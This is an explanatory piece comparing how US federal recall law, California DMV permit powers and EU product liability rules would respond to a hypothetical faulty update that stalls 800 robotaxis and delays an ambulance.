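Suppose a company installs a faulty update on 800 robotaxis overnight. At 5 pm the next day, all of them stop in traffic, and at 8 pm the company restores the old software. No car hits anyone, but an ambulance arrives late and a patient suffers lasting injury. The table compares the possible legal consequences under US federal and California law if this happened in San Francisco, and under the EU's new liability rules if it happened in Munich.

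| Law | Who can act | Ground | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal recall law | NHTSA, or the company itself | A defect that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents | Five working days for the company to report a defect it accepts; probably months if it disagrees |
| California's permits | The DMV | An unreasonable risk to the public | The same day in principle, though it took 22 days with Cruise |
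| EU product liability | The patient | Injury caused by a defective product | Months or years |

Probably none of these laws would shorten the three-hour stoppage. NHTSA might have trouble showing that the fault was a safety defect, and the company would already have removed the update by the time NHTSA asked. A recall could still create a public record and require the company to explain its repair.

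The DMV has the most useful power because it could refuse to let the fleet return until the company agreed to install updates in stages and showed that it could clear stalled cars quickly. Suspending the permit that evening would be less useful, since the cars would already have stopped. The DMV would need to know what had gone wrong, and the company would be its main source of information.

In Munich, the patient would have to show that the delay had caused the injury. Disclosure of the company's records could show when and why the car stopped, but not whether a faster ambulance would have prevented the injury. Even if the patient won, the company would pay only for that injury, not for the other losses caused by blocked traffic across the city.

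If the same update had instead made a single car hit a pedestrian, all three laws would be much easier to use. NHTSA would have a clear safety defect, the DMV could stop the other 799 cars before they did the same thing, and the victim would know which company to sue.
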